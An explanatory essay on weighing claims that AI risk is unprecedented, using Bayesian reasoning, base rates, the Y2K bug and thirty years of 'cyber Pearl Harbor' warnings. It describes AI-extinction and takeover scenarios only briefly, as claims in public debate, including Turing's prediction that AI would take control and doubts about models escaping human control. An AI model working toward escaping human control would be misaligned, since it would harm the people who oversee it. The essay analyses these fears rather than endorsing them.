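# How to weigh claims that an AI risk is unprecedented

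## What does it mean to call a risk unprecedented?

A risk is unprecedented if no earlier case is similar enough to learn from. Politicians, scientists and campaigners have applied the word to nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises, and now often apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). They usually want a government or company to take unusual action, and critics who reject the label usually answer that people have wrongly predicted disaster before. The two sides disagree about how reliable a guide the past is, which can be tested using probability theory and the history of earlier alarms.

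### The argument and its three steps

In October 2026 Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that what people did over the next two to ten years would decide the outcome, and that the time to pause AI development was now.

The argument has three steps. First, AI systems smarter than people are coming, and they will be something new. Second, people cannot judge from past experience how dangerous these systems will be. Irving expects the basic disputes about AI to stay open until it is too late to change course. Third, this situation therefore justifies an exceptional measure, a halt to development. Many claims that an AI risk is unprecedented follow the same pattern, though speakers often leave out the second step. Any one of the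 steps can be wrong even if the other two are right.

Past experience may apply to something new. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council in November 2026 that AI was changing economies and societies faster than institutions could adapt, and he called for a multilateral framework to manage the risk. Yet he took his standard from older industries. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account". The US senator Bernie Sanders reasoned similarly on 2 December, when he called AI a national emergency and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI with abilities beyond those of humans. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) quotes him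 on unsafe toys and on restaurants that make their customers sick, which the authorities investigate or shut down. Neither man could have used these comparisons, which are among his better arguments, while insisting that the past does not apply to AI.

Accepting that AI is new and that past cases offer no guidance does not settle what to do about it. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote to governments and AI developers on 14 September of a world "on the cusp of irreversible change". Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026) quotes this phrase and his warning of "unprecedented risks". He wanted states to verify what companies' models can do and to make companies report serious incidents. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) quotes him calling voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". Two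 days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed that companies take more time over safeguards and that third parties evaluate their models. Irving wants a pause, and Sanders wants a ban as well. All of them think something new has arrived, but they ask for different measures, so novelty cannot decide between a reporting duty and a ban. That choice depends on how likely and how bad the harm would be, and on whether the measure would prevent it without imposing too great a burden.

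Others want to hear how the harm would happen before they discuss any measure. Sauvik Das, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI and cybersecurity, says in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that he has not "yet seen a compelling argument of how it could materially happen".

Finally, a danger can deserve exceptional measures without being new. Large asteroids have struck the Earth many times. No government has ever had to cope with a large impact, but finding and deflecting asteroids may still be worth the money.

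### Three senses of the word

"Unprecedented" can mean that the event has never happened. No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a war with nuclear weapons, so nobody can work out how often such wars occur by counting them. Anyone estimating the risk has to rely on other evidence, such as the number of crises that came close.

Calling a risk unprecedented can also mean that the event would be larger than any before it. The strongest earthquake that instruments have recorded struck Chile in May 1960, with a magnitude of about 9.5. A stronger one would be unprecedented, but seismologists can extrapolate from many thousands of smaller earthquakes, with less certainty the further they go.

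A risk may also be unprecedented because a familiar harm comes about in a new way. Soldiers had died in battle for thousands of years before the German army released chlorine gas at Ypres in 1915. The opposing generals knew very little about gas, despite their long experience with casualties.

AI warnings use the word in all three senses, often within one speech. Sanders told the Senate that AI "poses an unprecedented threat to our economy", and *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) recalls a 2025 report from Sanders's office which warned that AI could wipe out nearly 100 million American jobs. That is a claim about size, because mass unemployment has happened before. About 13 million Americans were out of work in 1933, at the bottom of the Great Depression, and economists know a good deal about what mass unemployment does to a country. *UN rights chief warns how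 AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (Katanich, 2026) reports a speech in which Türk told the UN Human Rights Council of "unfamiliar, even unprecedented" threats to people's rights. The rights he listed in his letter a week later included privacy, food and health. Governments and companies have violated all of these before, so what is new must mostly be how AI threatens them, or on what scale. Irving and Sanders both fear human extinction, which has never happened.

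Evidence that a risk is unprecedented in one sense may not show that it is unprecedented in another. Showing that AI can now do an old kind of harm in a new way does not prove that the harm will be larger than before, let alone that it will be of a kind nobody has seen.

### New in a respect that changes the danger

Someone who calls an AI risk unprecedented needs to show that AI differs from earlier technologies in a way that changes the danger. Showing just any difference is not enough, because everything is new in some respect. Every flight has its own date, crew and weather, yet insurers still price flights from the record of earlier ones.

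The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such a difference can be overlooked. Regulators certified it as a version of the 737, which had been in service for decades, and most of what was new about it had no bearing on safety. But Boeing had added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and the 737's earlier record, though accurate, came from aircraft without that software. Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

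People made the opposite mistake with poison gas. It was new and horrifying, and it killed perhaps 90,000 of the roughly nine million soldiers who died in the First World War. The political scientist John Mueller, who has long argued that governments exaggerate threats, includes gas in a list of failed prophecies in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). He writes that a British prime minister and many others declared after the war that the next one would wipe out European civilisation, but when that war came, armies hardly used gas. The example is less comforting than he suggests. The predictions about gas and the end of civilisation were wrong, but people had reason to be afraid, because the next war killed more people than any before it, mostly by older means.

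A useful claim of novelty therefore specifies which feature is new, what has limited such harms until now, and why that limit would not hold against the new feature. For the 737 MAX, someone could have explained in a paragraph that pilots normally correct for a faulty reading, but that this plane's software would act on the reading repeatedly while they struggled to understand what was happening.

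### "This time is different"

Investors have long treated the words "this time is different" as a bad sign. In *This Time is Different*, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff (2009) named a syndrome after the phrase. They studied eight centuries of financial crises in sixty-six countries and found that rich and poor countries alike had repeatedly borrowed, crashed and recovered, and that each time experts had wrongly argued that the old rules of valuation no longer applied.

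Part of the reason is that major defaults usually come years or decades apart, long enough for policymakers and investors to think the danger has gone. Reinhart and Rogoff make this point in *This Time is Different*, a paper that preceded their book of the same name. People also mistook some old practices for new ones, such as government borrowing from a country's own citizens. Politicians are as prone to such mistakes as bankers. The American Interest's *Eight Centuries of Financial Folly* (2009), a review of the book, cites Gordon Brown, who was British prime minister when the 2008 crash came and had repeatedly claimed, as finance minister, to have built an economic framework that would end boom and bust.

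Reinhart and Rogoff's financial cases are a poor match for warnings about AI, though sceptics can quote "this time is different" against people who give them. In the financial cases, people claimed novelty as a reason to stop worrying about past disasters, whereas people who warn about AI claim it as a reason to stop relying on past safety. The finding counts against anyone who dismisses a known danger because conditions have changed, and that person may be an AI enthusiast or a critic. Even for finance, the evidence is limited, because a history of crises collects the occasions when confidence was misplaced and gives much less idea of how often somebody said that things had changed and was right.

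### Base rates and the weight of evidence

Reinhart and Rogoff's experts ignored the base rate, which is how often something happens in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, before anyone considers the details of the present one. Taking the outside view means judging a case by that record, while taking the inside view means judging it by how the particular case works.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who introduced this last distinction with Amos Tversky, often illustrated it with a failure of his own. In the 1970s he was helping to write a school textbook, and his team expected to finish in about two years, based on its progress so far. He then asked a colleague how other such teams had fared. The colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years to finish the book.

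Mueller takes an outside view of AI, using past predictions of general catastrophe as his reference class. One is Hans Morgenthau's statement in 1979 that the world was moving towards a strategic nuclear war. Judged by the record of such predictions, the next one will fail too. Das takes an inside view when he argues that shortages of chips and good data are obstacles to building models that improve themselves out of human control. Irving also takes an inside view when he asks which capabilities an AI system would need to kill everyone. Neither view is reliable alone, because an inside view can leave out whatever its author failed to think of, as Kahneman's did, and an outside view is only as good as its reference class, which is disputed for AI.

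To combine the two, we need to know how strong the evidence about the present case is. The likelihood ratio measures this as how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence gives us no reason to believe or doubt the claim, however alarming it sounds. For example, Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, notes that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans. If some experts will say this whether or not the danger is close, such a warning is weak evidence that it is close.

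Bayes' rule gives the sum. Write the starting probability as odds, and multiply by the likelihood ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose 1% of claims of a certain kind turn out to be true, so the odds that any one of them is true are 1 to 99. If we then find evidence that is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, the odds become 10 to 99. That is a probability of 10 out of 109, or about 9%.

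Counting cases helps show why this figure is right, though many people expect a much higher one. If 10 of 1,000 such claims are true, and the evidence turns up for 80% of the true claims and 8% of the false ones, then it turns up for 8 true claims and about 79 false ones. Good evidence therefore raises the probability that a claim is true from 1% to about 9%. The claim is still unlikely because there are so many more false claims for which the evidence can turn up by chance.

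| Starting probability | After evidence ten times likelier if the claim is true | After a second, independent piece of the same strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

The starting estimate matters as much as the evidence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10%. Someone who starts from 1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 to reach Coxon's estimate, and of 99 to reach Irving's 50%. Someone who starts from 10% already agrees with Coxon and needs a ratio of only 9 to reach Irving's estimate. Irving says that he does not claim precision and that his figure reflects how many basic questions are unresolved. But an open question by itself leaves the odds where the base rate and the evidence so far have put them, rather than making them even.

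The last column of the table applies only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that AI could go "very badly", and Elon Musk pointed back to his own 2014 warning. These people read one another and were reacting to the same events. Anyone who multiplies by ten for each of them will become nearly certain based on what may be a single piece of evidence.

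### Two ways of being wrong

A person judging such claims can believe in a danger that does not exist (a false alarm) or dismiss a real one because nothing like it has happened before (a missed break).

Either mistake is easy to avoid completely. Rejecting all 1,000 of the claims above raises no false alarms but misses all 10 real dangers, while accepting them all misses nothing but raises 990 false alarms. Accepting only the claims backed by the evidence raises 79 false alarms and misses 2 dangers. Relaxing the rule to catch those two would mean accepting another 911 false claims. With a given body of evidence, reducing one error increases the other, and only better evidence can reduce both. If the evidence turned up for 8 of the true claims and only 8 of the false ones, false alarms would fall from 79 to 8 and no more dangers would be missed.

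Where to draw the line depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the probability of a break with the past is 9% and the precaution would work, acting makes sense when missing the break would do more than about ten times as much harm as a needless precaution. Sanders told the Senate that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but that he "would rather be safe than sorry". That reasoning leaves out the harm from a needless precaution. Sanders thinks that AI could benefit humanity under proper controls, and an unnecessary ban would delay some of that benefit. It might also make the next warning harder to believe. Mueller's list has the opposite gap, since it includes the prophecies that failed but leaves out how much harm would follow if one came true.

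This calculation is harder to apply to extinction, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. But if the loss is large enough, almost any probability will justify almost any precaution, which amounts to accepting every claim, including the 990 false alarms. Someone who warns of extinction still has to argue that it is likely enough to act on.

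## Was the millennium bug a false alarm or a disaster averted?

The millennium bug, also called Y2K, was a fault in the way computers stored dates. Engineers feared it would make machines all over the world fail at the same time on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on the day. Many people concluded that the danger had been a myth, but those who worked on the repairs tend to believe they prevented a disaster.

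### The fault, the forecasts and the bill

Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, and programmers saved some of it by writing 1965 as 65. This worked as long as every date fell in the same century. In 1999, a computer could find the age of someone born in 1950 by subtracting 50 from 99 to get 49, but in 2000 it would subtract 50 from 00 and get minus 50. The historian Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, explains that a system might then keep running, fill its records with errors or stop working, and that engineers could rarely predict which. The US government made six-digit dates, with two digits for the year, a federal standard in 1968. Robert Bemer, a computer scientist, warned about two-digit years in print in 1971 and more plainly in 1979, but politicians took little notice until the 1990s.

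This fault was more frightening than ordinary software errors because it could hit so many systems at once. A backup computer of the same design would fail alongside the machine it backed up. No one knew how many of the chips inside pumps, lifts and power stations kept track of the date. Forecasts ranged from a few days of nuisance to the collapse of electricity and banking. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, predicted a worldwide recession, mainly because he thought the bug would disrupt oil supplies.

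The US Commerce Department published a calmer forecast six weeks before the date. In *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, Brown and Campbell (1999) correctly predicted no more than a transient effect on economic growth, although their department conceded that there were "no close historical analogies" to the bug. The bug would cause a familiar harm, computer failure, in a new way. Without a close precedent, Brown and Campbell considered how firms would behave and what had already gone wrong. Firms stood to lose customers if their systems failed, so they had good reason to repair them. Most had also met some date errors before the New Year and had fixed them quickly.

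Brown and Campbell put American spending at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, gives a worldwide range of $300 billion to $500 billion but says the evidence for it is poor.

### What went wrong

Tests and early failures before 2000 showed that the fault was real. Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped anyone from getting in or out. A Swedish nuclear utility tried the same with its reactor's computers, which could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. In the last days of December 1999, some card machines in British shops began to reject valid cards because they checked dates four working days ahead.

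Most of the failures in January 2000 were small. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250, as if a film had been rented for a hundred years. Eight hundred slot machines at a Delaware racetrack stopped working. Systems that warn pilots of sudden wind shifts failed at six American airports, and technicians had them all working again in just over two hours. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a faulty repair.

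The most serious case in Thomas's account caused irreversible harm. Nine British hospitals used a program called PathLAN to help screen pregnant women for Down's syndrome, which is more likely the older the mother is. The program had worked for a decade, but from January 2000 it got the women's dates of birth wrong. More than 150 women received wrong results, and women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Unlike a broken slot machine, PathLAN kept producing plausible results, so nobody knew it needed repair. The error came to light only because a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

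### Why a quiet New Year proves little

When preparation prevents a disaster, the danger looks exaggerated afterwards. Because of this preparedness paradox, the quiet of January 2000 is very weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated. Suppose that a quiet New Year had a 90% chance if the danger was real and engineers had repaired the important systems, and a 99% chance if people had exaggerated the danger from the start. The likelihood ratio is then 99 to 90, or 1.1. Someone who thought the two accounts equally likely on New Year's Eve should have raised their probability of exaggeration from 50% to about 52%.

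The paradox also affected what people were willing to argue beforehand. The Australian economist Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, describes the incentives inside organisations. A manager who argued for fewer repairs stood to gain little and would be blamed for any breakdown, perhaps in court, while one who wanted every system checked ran almost no risk and could credit the checks if the New Year passed quietly. Since nearly everyone had reason to endorse the repairs whether or not the danger was grave, outsiders could learn little about the danger from their agreement.

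Better evidence has to come from places that did not prepare. Such a place had perhaps a 10% chance of a quiet New Year if the danger was real, and a 99% chance if it was exaggerated. A quiet New Year there has a likelihood ratio of about ten, so it should move the same observer from 50% to 91% confidence that the danger was exaggerated.

### The places that prepared little

Several places had prepared much less than the English-speaking countries, which gives historians something like a natural experiment, since no researcher chose who would prepare. Italy's official committee on the bug first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the New Year. Brown and Campbell judged Russia and several of its neighbours even less prepared than China, and Quiggin says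 most of Eastern Europe ignored the problem. The American and Australian governments planned to evacuate embassy staff from some unprepared countries, and partly carried out those plans. Surveys had also found many of the 23 million small businesses in the United States unready.

None of these places suffered serious disruption. As an example of a failure in Eastern Europe, an Australian government report cited a Slovenian weekly magazine that had printed the wrong date.

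Quiggin, who had written sceptical newspaper columns about the bug since 1998, concludes that most of the spending was "unproductive or, at least, misdirected". He argues that, except in a few critical systems, organisations should have waited for errors to appear and then fixed them, as they do with other software faults. Engineers call this "fix on failure".

Quiggin also argues that people could have known this by the middle of 1999. Many systems had begun to handle dates in 2000 by then, and the consultancy Gartner expected 35% of all failures to occur during 1999. That left about twice as many failures still to come. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system, the argument goes, none should have been expected later. But large organisations had been repairing their critical systems for years, so the quiet of 1999 could also have been the result of preparation. The argument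 works only for organisations that had made no repairs, and Quiggin doesn't say how many there were.

### Other reasons for the quiet

Defenders of the repairs have other explanations for what happened in Italy and Russia. The simplest is that these countries depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with older machines should have suffered more, since the fault was most common in old programs.

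The spending figures are a bigger problem for him. Thomas cites estimates that Italy spent $2.5 billion on the bug in 1999, or about $97 for each telephone line, against $195 in the United States (the analysts counted telephones because nobody knew how many computers each country had). Italy had therefore prepared about half as much as the United States that year, which was still substantial. Its quiet New Year suggests that the extra American spending achieved little, but it is much weaker evidence of what would have happened with no repairs at all.

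Late starters may also have benefited from repairs that others had paid for. Suppliers corrected software they sold worldwide, and countries that began early paid to develop tools that found date errors automatically. In 1996, repairing a line of code cost between $1 and $2, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead, it fell to a few cents. Quiggin replies that if waiting worked so well, Australia should have waited too. That is fair advice for one country, but if every country had waited, there would have been no tools or corrections to use.

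Many small firms did suffer failures and fixed them. The US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion cited surveys in which more than 70% of companies had encountered date errors before the New Year, almost all of them unknown to the public. This explains why so few failures were reported, but it also supports Quiggin's argument, because fix on failure worked for these firms. That approach would not have worked for PathLAN, where nobody noticed the failure for some time, or for any system whose first failure could kill people.

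These explanations make the natural experiment considerably weaker evidence. If a country that prepared little had a 50% chance of escaping a real danger, instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2. An observer who started out 50% confident that the bug was a false alarm then ends up about 66% confident. Adding Russia and Slovenia to Italy does not raise this by much, because if inherited repairs saved one of them, they probably saved the others.

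### Cambridge University's systems

Quiggin's paper came four years after the event. Ross Anderson, a computer security specialist at Cambridge, published his findings on 11 December 1999, before anyone knew whether he was right.

Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, admits that he once took the danger seriously enough to buy a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well. In July 1998 he told the university's staff that he saw a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours, and a 15% chance of lesser disruption, such as the failure of some local utilities. He thought it 60% likely that business failures abroad would cause trouble in Britain. The remaining 20% was for no measurable damage to the economy, which he called "quite possible but don't bet on it".

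Anderson was sceptical of the worst predictions because he had evidence of how often firms failed after losing their computers. Companies selling backup computers had long claimed that the average firm could not survive long without its machines. In 1993 an IRA bomb at Bishopsgate, in London's financial district, wiped out the systems of hundreds of firms, and Anderson found no report of any going out of business.

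The university went on to check its own systems. It had somewhat over 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which treated patients, ran particle accelerators, flew survey aircraft and served dinners. Anderson thought them a better guide to small and medium-sized organisations than a random sample of the same size. Most of their systems were fine, and he sorted the faulty ones into five groups:

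- Most needed only someone to reset the date in January.
- Some would show a wrong date that their users could ignore, such as a heart monitor whose tapes doctors read straight away.
- Some were instruments that researchers had built for themselves, so a late repair would inconvenience nobody else.
- Some would have failed without new software, which the manufacturers had supplied in time. All the affected major equipment, such as scanners, was in this group.
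- Some would fail and had no remedy, so the university replaced them. They included several radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms.

Even in the last group, nothing would have caused a catastrophe if everyone had ignored it until January. Staff could, for example, have replaced an electronic door lock with a metal one in half an hour. Anderson concluded that most of the effort had been wasted and predicted that "while lots of things may break, few of them will matter much".

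He was right, and he had changed his mind because of evidence that anyone could have gathered. He still thought a big company might collapse, some major industrial accidents would happen, and panic by the public or the government might do more harm in Britain than the bug itself. These fears proved excessive too. He also noticed that his warnings of 1997 and 1998 had received massive coverage, while journalists found his reassurance boring.

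His sample does have a gap, because a university can send its students home if the power fails, as he pointed out, but a bank cannot close for a term. He also excluded the scanners from his search for serious dangers because their manufacturers had provided the patches anyway. His study therefore measures how much an organisation gained by checking its own systems after its suppliers had done their work. It does not show what would have happened if the suppliers had done nothing.

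### The view from the repair work

Martyn Thomas knew the large systems that were missing from Anderson's sample. He led the accountancy firm Deloitte's international work on the bug for several years and later audited the repair programme at Britain's air traffic control service. He also had a professional stake in the repairs, as Quiggin had a stake in his predictions.

Thomas regards the millennium bug as a near miss and the repairs as a major success. He holds that engineers found and corrected thousands of errors that would otherwise have caused failures, such as Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile not firing. BP told his consultants that finding one error on its oil platforms had justified its whole programme.

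Finding a fault does not prove that it would have caused a disaster. The Swedish reactor shut down, which is usually the safest response to a computer fault. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates, of which some 4%, or about three, had a fault. Kraft had good reason to look for them, since a faulty controller could leave food undercooked. But a disaster on the scale people feared would have required failures to spread from one company to the next, and Thomas accepts that systems turned out to be less tightly connected than engineers had thought. He also accepts that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the threat, partly to make sales. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew contained no clock.

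These three accounts agree more than their conclusions suggest. The fault was real, and large organisations were right to repair the systems they could not run without. Looking back after twenty-five years, Quiggin agreed in *Y2K* that the repairs had been a success for programmers with such systems, though he still thought it absurd to have checked microwave ovens. The forecasts of general collapse were wrong, and neither Anderson's findings nor Thomas's list of faults gives much reason to think they would have come true without the repairs. It also seems clear that many smaller organisations gained little from their own checks, because they depended on their suppliers to correct the faults.

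The millennium bug was a real threat to hospitals, banks and air traffic control, but not to civilisation. Nobody knows how much of the money went on the real threat and how much on the false alarm. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its government accounted for the programme in a 17-page report that did not compare costs with benefits.

### The bug in the arguments of 2026

People who think fears of AI are empty often cite the millennium bug. Strom (2026) wrote in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, published in September on the conservative website Hot Air, that circumstantial evidence pointed to a planned panic, though he admitted there was no direct proof. In a second article that day, *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (2026), he accused AI companies of using fear to build a cartel. Yet he also counted cyberattacks among the real dangers of AI. From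 the political left, Willies (2026) accepted in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids* that the bug was real, but argued that fear of it caused a spending frenzy and that corporations were now making money from anxiety about AI.

The history supports part of this. Sellers did exaggerate the bug, the predictions of collapse failed, and few people inside organisations had any reason to object to the spending. The episode fits Willies's version better than Strom's, because nobody staged the date fault. But it cannot show that warnings about AI are empty. It is only one failed prediction of collapse in the reference class, and an unusual one, because engineers understood the fault and could set a clock forward to see what would happen, which nobody can do with an AI system that does not exist yet.

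Others cite the same case as a model to follow. AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos have been finding software flaws faster than companies can repair them. *Anthropic's Mythos is Here* (Mogull, 2026) calls this a "Y2K-level moment" and argues that the world coped with the bug because governments put national resources behind the repairs. Mogull is the chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wants a similar effort now. He worries that his bank and his power company do not know how to fix flaws fast enough (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

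The record offers good evidence for coordinating repairs. When a supplier corrected a product, customers everywhere could benefit, including those who had never heard of the bug, and shared tools made the work far cheaper. Anderson also saw what happened without coordination when Britain's Medical Devices Agency refused to set up a clearing house for information about faulty equipment. Hundreds of hospitals and medical schools wrote separately to the same manufacturers and received the same evasive answers. The US government now has a programme, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the response to flaws that AI finds. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises overblown but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to repair first. A coalition led by OpenAI had some success with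 coordination in the autumn, when it spent two months preparing repairs for the PHP2Shell flaws, a critical pair in a widely used web language, before making them public.

Supporters of the comparison recognise its limits. The technology writer Dash (2026), in *Y2K 2.0*, points out that this time nobody knows which systems are faulty or when the deadline is. Criminals can also now search anywhere for unrepaired computers, which nobody was doing in Italy in January 2000, so countries and small firms that do little have less reason to expect to be as lucky as Italy was. Fixing systems only after they fail is a poor plan if the failure lets a thief copy a hospital's records, because the repair can't undo the theft.

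Rushed repairs carry their own risks, as the Pentagon learned when its repair went wrong. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. It also describes a week of outages at Microsoft, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and others, which suggested that rushed repairs were breaking things. Commentators have given the surge in flaws at least 25 names, including "Vulnpocalypse" and "Patchmageddon". Lindsey Cerkovnik, who was then in charge of responding to such flaws at the US government's cybersecurity agency, objected in August that these names make a serious threat sound silly and unsolvable, and so make it harder to act.

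## What did thirty years of "cyber Pearl Harbor" warnings get right and wrong?

A "cyber Pearl Harbor" would be a surprise computer attack that wrecked a country's power, transport or banking systems and killed people. The phrase refers to Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941, which killed about 2,400 people and brought the United States into the Second World War. American officials have warned of such a computer attack since the 1990s, and none has happened. Unlike the millennium bug, this danger had no set date when everyone could see what happened, so it is harder to say whether the warnings were wrong or only early.

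### From Schwartau to Panetta

Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. Four years later the Pentagon asked RAND, a think tank, to explore what such an attack might involve. RAND ran an exercise called "The Day After ... in Cyberspace" from January to June 1995. According to Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996), senior security officials took part alongside executives from telephone and computer companies.

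*Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes a RAND exercise in which players managed an imaginary crisis in the year 2000. Iran threatened its neighbours while communications and information systems failed in the United States. The paper concluded that such a war would have no front line and that an attacker would need neither much money nor a state's support. It also called the danger "largely a hypothetical problem" and accepted that companies might protect their systems well enough without being told to. The players took the threat more seriously the longer they discussed it. But because RAND had invented the crisis, the discussion could teach them very little about how likely an attack was, though it could show them how one might unfold.

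Officials who adopted the phrase were less cautious. In *Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'*, Perera (2012) searched a newspaper archive and found that the director of the CIA had used Schwartau's version in June 1996. A month later Jamie Gorelick, the deputy attorney general, told senators that "we will have a cyber-equivalent of Pearl Harbor at some point". By 1998 Senator Jon Kyl thought the comparison was too mild.

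Leon Panetta made the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" famous. At his confirmation hearing for defence secretary, he warned of an attack that would cripple the electrical grid and the financial system (*Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor*, 2016). *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't* (Lawson and Valeriano, 2020) quotes his better-known warning of October 2012, about an attack that would cause "physical destruction and the loss of life" and "paralyze and shock the nation". He was still giving the warning in 2019.

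### The evidence behind the warnings

In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Lawson and Middleton (2019) analyzed the rhetoric and content of American public debate about a "cyber Pearl Harbor" from 1991 until just before Russia's operations against the 2016 presidential election. They found that the phrase kept largely the same meaning for those 25 years: catastrophic physical damage from attacks on infrastructure. Government officials did most to spread the idea, and journalists repeated their claims uncritically. The officials were often vague about who would attack, and often offered no evidence.

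Officials deserve credit for keeping the meaning of "cyber Pearl Harbor" stable, because that gives us a definite prediction to check. Their thin evidence is harder to excuse, and some of them knew it was thin. Staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations admitted in *Security in Cyberspace* (1996) that nobody had assembled enough data for a reliable assessment, then called what they did know "extremely disturbing".

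The best-known statistic of the period was that hackers had broken into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor*, a 1998 article in Issues in Science and Technology by George Smith, an early sceptic, traced the figure to a Pentagon agency that had received about 500 reports of intrusions. The agency believed that only one intrusion in 500 was reported, so it multiplied 500 by 500. Even the 500 reports included users' mistakes and harmless probes, according to the scientist who had led the Air Force's investigation of a real break-in.

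Political scientists use the term "threat inflation" for presenting a threat as larger or more urgent than a disinterested reading of the evidence supports. *Loving the Cyber Bomb* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) illustrates this with the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. Officials referred to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons alike as "weapons of mass destruction", which associated far less destructive weapons with the horror of a nuclear explosion. They also told reporters anonymously that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. *The New York Times* printed this on its front page, and Vice President Dick Cheney then cited the newspaper on television, so the public seemed to have two sources for the claim even though both were the government.

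Brito and Watkins found the same habits in *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Richard Knake. The book describes a fifteen-minute attack that kills several thousand Americans. Most of its checkable evidence concerned much cruder attacks, in which hackers flood a website with requests until it stops responding, as in Estonia in 2007. Clarke and Knake also blamed hackers for a blackout in Brazil that investigators had traced to soot on power-line insulators.

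Clarke and Knake suggested that nobody had seen a worse attack because attackers were saving their best weapons. They may have been right, but under that theory even a powerful enemy would launch weak attacks, so the weak attacks were no evidence either way about how powerful the attackers were.

Many of the people giving warnings had something to gain. Smith pointed out that a main author of a 1997 Pentagon advisory report, which called for $580 million of research into computer security, was an executive at a company that sold it. Both sides also had leanings on regulation. Clarke and Knake, who gave warnings, wanted to regulate internet providers and power companies, while the sceptics Brito and Watkins worked at the Mercatus Center, which generally opposes regulation.

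The sceptics also dismissed a claim that later gained strong support. Clarke and Knake had written that foreign hackers were already inside the systems that run American utilities, and Brito and Watkins called this speculation. In February 2024 American security agencies announced that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had broken into energy, water, transport and communications companies. The group had kept access to some of them for at least five years, and the agencies believed it wanted to be able to cause disruption in a war. Brito and Watkins were right to ask for evidence in 2011, but the lack of public evidence was a poor reason to think the claim false, because governments keep such discoveries secret.

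### What came instead

Hackers mostly stole things. In 2015 the US government discovered that Chinese hackers had copied the records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. In 2016 Russian intelligence officers stole Democratic Party emails and leaked them during the election campaign. In 2020 it emerged that Russian spies had entered several government departments through an update to software made by the company SolarWinds. Some commentators called the personnel office and SolarWinds breaches a cyber Pearl Harbor, but Lawson and Valeriano object that neither caused anything close to the death and destruction the phrase had always meant. Meanwhile, criminals built an industry out of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay.

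A few attacks came closer to what Panetta described:

| Date | Attack | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2015 | Hackers switch off parts of Ukraine's electricity network | About 225,000 customers lose power for up to six hours |
| 17 December 2016 | Malicious software shuts down a substation near Kyiv | About a fifth of the city's power is lost for an hour |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya wipes computers in Ukraine and then worldwide | About $10 billion, by the White House's estimate |
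| 7 May 2021 | Ransomware hits Colonial Pipeline in the United States | The country's largest fuel pipeline stops for five days, and the company pays a ransom of $4.4 million |

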